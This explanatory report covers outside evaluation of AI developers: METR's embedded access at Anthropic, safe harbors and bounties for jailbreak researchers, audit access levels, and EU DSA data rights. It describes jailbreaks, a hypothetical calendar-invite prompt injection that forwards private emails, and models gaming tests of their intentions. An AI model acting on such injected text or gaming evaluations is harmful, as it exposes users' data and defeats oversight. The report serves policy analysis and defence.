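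Whatever the truth, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator may become an issue in a dismissal. California's SB 53 would give them little protection, since it does not cover what they tell an outside evaluator. Anthropic's encouragement to speak freely with METR helps, but it is not a promise that nobody will suffer for doing so. It would be better to have a written rule that lists what staff must not share and protects employees who share anything else in good faith. The evaluator could also ask the company directly for sensitive documents, so that no employee had to decide whether to hand them over.

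### How independent is METR?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the comparison. A bank examiner works for the government, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and will know that the company can withdraw it.

Gyges ranks this objection last, behind METR's close ties to Anthropic, but it is probably the most serious. Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel METR after publicly announcing the arrangement, but it could make the access less useful by answering slowly or refusing requests. METR can report such behaviour, which gives it some leverage, but it cannot compel the company to hand over a record or delay a model. METR can still do more for the public than a bank examiner in one respect, because an examiner's findings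 about an individual bank usually remain confidential.

In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Some of Gyges's criticism therefore applies better to Anthropic's comparison with banks than to METR's own claims.

**Money** is a second concern. AI companies give METR free use of their models, which also supports METR's own research and engineering. Gyges values this access at millions of dollars. The article also links METR to Anthropic through donors. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker for AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR all along but admits to having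 no proof.

An accountant would find these links troubling, but METR depends less on any one of them than it used to. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million in six months, so the RAND grant is a small part of its funding. METR may find it harder to stop depending on free use of models, because it needs them for its work and only the companies can supply them.

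**Personal ties** are harder to measure. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Coefficient Giving's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

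People also move between evaluators and AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. In July 2025, when Korbak and Balesni published a paper together on monitoring AI's written reasoning, Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research, another evaluator. Both were at OpenAI a year later. Such moves spread expertise, and an evaluator who has trained large models will know better where to look for problems. But an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's rule against owning its shares does not remove this incentive, since the shares would come with the new job. A waiting period between evaluating a company and joining it would reduce the temptation, but it would also make evaluators even harder to recruit.

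**Staff numbers** are the most immediate limit. METR has told journalists it employs about 35 people, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction work directly on evaluating models. The six at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and Anthropic has thousands of employees. Teams of six at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would require 54 people. A statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with new models, developers' safety claims and requests for assessments.

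The money from donors and from Accenture's plan should help, but training people who can judge these models takes time. Until then, METR has to choose what to examine. A small team can still be useful if the company cannot predict what it will examine, just as a tax office deters fraud without auditing everyone.

METR's reports so far give some evidence that it does not just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. In November it found that the company might already have crossed a warning threshold, and in May it found that an earlier report had not adequately supported its conclusion. But these were disagreements about evidence, and neither threatened a product. Nobody yet knows what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if a harsh finding could delay a valuable release.

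More access also creates a security risk for the company. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models and run up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and has since spent more on security. Working on Anthropic's laptops should limit how much confidential material METR has to store itself, but the risk is a fair reason for a developer to be careful about whom it admits.

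### From pledge to law

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This could bring evaluators into companies that would not otherwise have invited them. But a company could work with an outside firm without giving it anything like METR's access, for instance by paying a consultant to test a finished model for a week and forbidding publication of the results.

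In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation that would go further. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law, a company could no longer remove its evaluators, but the law would not by itself loosen METR's ties to Anthropic, which Gyges considers the bigger problem.

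David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase describes rules that serve the industry they are meant to control. Anthropic can afford to house evaluators and would benefit if competitors had to do the same, while a start-up might struggle much more with the cost and delay. Lawmakers could meet part of this objection by exempting smaller companies, as California does for its most demanding duties. They would also have to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, because companies would favour lenient ones, and those with Anthropic's money could train and fund the whole profession.

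A different objection comes from inside METR. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but AI developers do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its intentions only because training taught it what the test rewards.

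Anthropic says that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. A law that made their approval a condition for training or release might turn the private judgement of a few people into an official certificate. Cotra would rather the evidence be published, so that other researchers can dispute it and gradually work out the standards. Evaluators could help before anyone agrees on a pass mark by confirming that the published evidence is genuine and that the company has not left out unfavourable results.

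## Access for independent researchers without a contract

METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement, but most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer beyond its terms of service. These terms often prohibit tests that safety researchers need to run. For example, a researcher may break them by asking a chatbot how to make a poison, even if the purpose is to test whether it will answer.

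### What a researcher risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It found that the terms of popular systems prohibit much of the research that has exposed weaknesses in AI models, such as work on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A company can enforce its terms by closing the researcher's account or suing.

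To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. An academic may also lose access needed for unrelated work.

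A lawsuit is less likely but could cost far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access their computers without permission, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unclear how these laws apply to tricking a model. In February 2024, OpenAI argued in court that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its copyright case, which gave researchers a reason to worry.

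Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty platform HackerOne points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions, that some researchers choose less sensitive topics or share findings only with close contacts. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they spoke with people who do this research and not with those who had decided against it. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This gives researchers only limited reassurance, since they can't know in advance which test will get their account suspended.

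### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues propose a two-part safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research under stated conditions. GovAI also proposes a safe harbor, for incident reports, but it would protect companies rather than researchers.

**The legal promise** is that the company will not sue the researcher. The company would treat the research as authorised under computer fraud law, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. Some countries make it a crime to generate certain kinds of images, whatever the motive, so only governments can protect researchers who test whether a model will produce them.

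Under the **technical promise**, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would review requests for access independently and promptly, offer an appeal after a suspension, and reinstate anyone it wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has opened to testing;
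- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid harming users or disrupting the service;
- stop if they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company must not be the only one to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

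The risk that criminals would pose as researchers is a weak objection to the legal promise but a much stronger one to the technical promise. Legal protection depends on what people do, so someone who sells a jailbreak would not get it. But a company's filters have to allow or block a request when it arrives, and if they allow a question about making a pathogen, the company cannot take back the answer when it later finds bad faith.

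Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Advance approval would reduce the security risk, but it might leave out people without an institution, such as Southen. The alternative, an appeal after suspension, is open to everyone but interrupts the research.

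### What companies promise now

After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it was public, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. Cohere, another developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

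In January 2026, HackerOne published standard terms that any customer can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that does so promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. These terms closely match the legal promise. HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted them or mention account suspensions in its announcement.

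Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the version of its bounty policy dated 7 May 2026 leaves the field for the AI safe harbor blank. The policy still gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its rules, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of models, so the promise does not appear to cover such testing. Someone who finds a way into an Anthropic server therefore has more protection than someone who gets Claude to explain how to make a weapon, even if both report what they found immediately.

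Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, which it sets itself no deadline to provide. A fixed 90-day period would give the company time to fix the flaws without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

### One flaw from report to repair

A safe harbor protects the person who reports a flaw but does not ensure that anyone fixes it. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), outsiders who find a flaw currently either email the developer, and may never hear of it again, or post it on social media. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues, proposes a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbors, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would track known flaws and what developers do about them.

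Suppose a doctoral student discovers that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant forward its user's private emails to a stranger. Under the proposal, the case might go like this:

1. **On 1 March** the student submits the form. It identifies the product and version, gives the exact steps and describes the harm. The attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts, all on the student's own accounts.
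2. **The developer** repeats the test and confirms the flaw. Because of the safe harbor, it neither closes the student's account nor threatens to sue.
3. **The centre** alerts other developers whose assistants read calendars. Two of them find the same flaw. Appel calls such flaws "transferable", because systems with similar data or designs often share them.
4. **The developers** change their assistants to ask the user before sending an email to a new address. The student tries the attack another 40 times, and it fails every time.
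5. **On 30 May**, after 90 days, the student publishes the finding, and the centre records which companies have fixed the flaw.

The weak point is verifying repairs. If the attack still worked 7% of the time, a test of 40 attempts would miss it about once in 18 tests. Ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time, so a programmer can often confirm a fix with one test. A repaired model needs many tests and may become vulnerable again after its next round of training. The centre would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal. In April 2025 the researchers were building a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with partners.

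### Credits and bounties

Developers already give outside researchers some help, mostly as free use of their models or payments for flaws.

| Programme | Who can take part | What they receive | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researcher access | People at universities, research organisations and non-profits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models, valid for a year | OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
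| Anthropic's researcher access | People working on AI safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Usually $1,000 in credits for its standard models | None listed for the programme |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty, 2025 | Vetted applicants and invited experts | $25,000 for the first prompt to defeat the safeguards on all ten test questions | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts and findings |
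| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and free use of a model for testing | Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they take part |

The credits don't protect researchers from having their accounts suspended. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, participants must still follow the usage policy and can appeal if they believe OpenAI suspended them by mistake. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* also rules out an exemption, except for researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, who can ask the company to label the researcher's account as approved. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues warned that access often depended on whom a researcher knew, and criticized companies for not answering rejected applicants. Anthropic still doesn't reply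 to them, explaining that it sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week.

The jailbreak bounties pay much better, but researchers must give up the right to publish. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* are just as strict. Secrecy is reasonable while a method of extracting instructions for a biological weapon still works, but after that it mainly prevents other developers and the public from learning how the safeguard failed. People who don't want to join a bounty program can submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page.

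In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws other than jailbreaks, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent. The attack must work at least half the time, so the invented calendar flaw, which works 30% of the time, wouldn't qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this threshold because an attack that works only once can do serious damage. It also reports that the programme had paid only six rewards, recently averaging $250. The post's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders can't check this because the company doesn't publish which reports it rejects. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products and also excludes jailbreaks.

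Bounties for conventional security flaws are far better established. OpenAI's program had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November the company raised the top payment to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Outsiders can find serious problems of this kind. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with help from an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

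Some outsiders can also get models with weaker safeguards. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes how Anthropic expanded a programme for vetted cybersecurity professionals. As with the credits and the jailbreak bounties, the company decides who gets access.

### Is asking questions enough?

Even a perfect safe harbor would only let researchers send inputs to a model and read its outputs without fear of reprisal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this "black-box" testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. It calls for auditors to also have "white-box" access, meaning full access to the model's inner workings, and information about how the developer built and tested the model.

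Black-box testers can only sample a model's behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A tester with white-box access can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the probability of a forbidden answer, and so can search for failures much more efficiently.

Longpre and colleagues also point out that an outside tester often cannot tell whether the model itself refused to answer, a separate filter blocked the question, or the website cut off the response. The difference matters because someone who steals a copy of the model does not have to get past the filter. A tester can learn more by briefly retraining the model on a few examples. If it then starts answering questions about pathogens, the dangerous knowledge was already in the model and its earlier refusals gave little protection.

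*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box tests show how the system people use would behave in practice, require no knowledge of its design and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough.

The main objection to white-box access is security. Anyone with a copy of a model can train away its safeguards, and every additional copy increases the risk of theft. Developers also fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could test a model without receiving a copy, either through a special remote interface or on the company's premises, under a contract with penalties for leaks. That answers much of the security objection, but the developer has to pay for the interface, computing power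 and staff to help. Large developers can afford this for a few auditors, but hardly for thousands of applicants a week.

These safeguards would also turn an independent researcher into a contracted evaluator. Researchers who want to avoid a contract can study open models on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the independent research was on Meta's Llama models because nobody could close the researcher's account. But to find out whether a flaw in an open model also exists in a closed one, a researcher has to test the closed model under its terms of service.

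### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This right does not depend on a company's goodwill. Researchers can use it to study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections and children.

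1. **The researcher applies** to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.
2. **The coordinator decides** whether the project needs the data. If so, it approves the applicant as a "vetted researcher" and sends the company a formal request.
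3. **The company has 15 days to object.** It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.
4. **The coordinator rules on the objection** within another 15 days.

A company therefore can't reject a request because it dislikes the research, and a regulator makes the final decision on trade secrets. But Anthropic can reject an application for credits for any reason.

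Vetted researchers have been able to apply only since October 2025, and there is little public evidence yet of what they have obtained. The clearest disputes concern a separate part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible data such as posts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to this data too difficult. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting such data automatically. The fine also covered misleading account badges and a poor advertising archive.

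Fines under the Digital Services Act now total €870 million, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). AliExpress and Temu account for 86% of that and X for the rest, so the Commission has not fined Meta or TikTok under the act.

Article 40 became relevant to AI developers in August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties begin four months after a company receives notice, so ChatGPT's begin in December. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission used the search engine category because ChatGPT can search the web and the act has no category for AI services. OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 40 covers only ChatGPT's search functions.

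The meaning of "data" may be an even bigger problem. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the act never defines the word and that platforms tend to take it to mean ready-made, anonymous statistics. Suppose a psychologist wants to study how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention self-harm. OpenAI might offer monthly counts of such conversations, but the psychologist would need the conversations themselves to see whether the answers made things worse. Those are among the most private records a company can hold, so a coordinator would have good reason to require heavy redaction or a secure reading room.

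Article 40 also does not give researchers the right to attack a model or inspect its inner workings. A vetted researcher who wanted to test ChatGPT for jailbreaks would still need OpenAI's permission. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the act, in which researchers can ask for a definition of data and a category for AI services.
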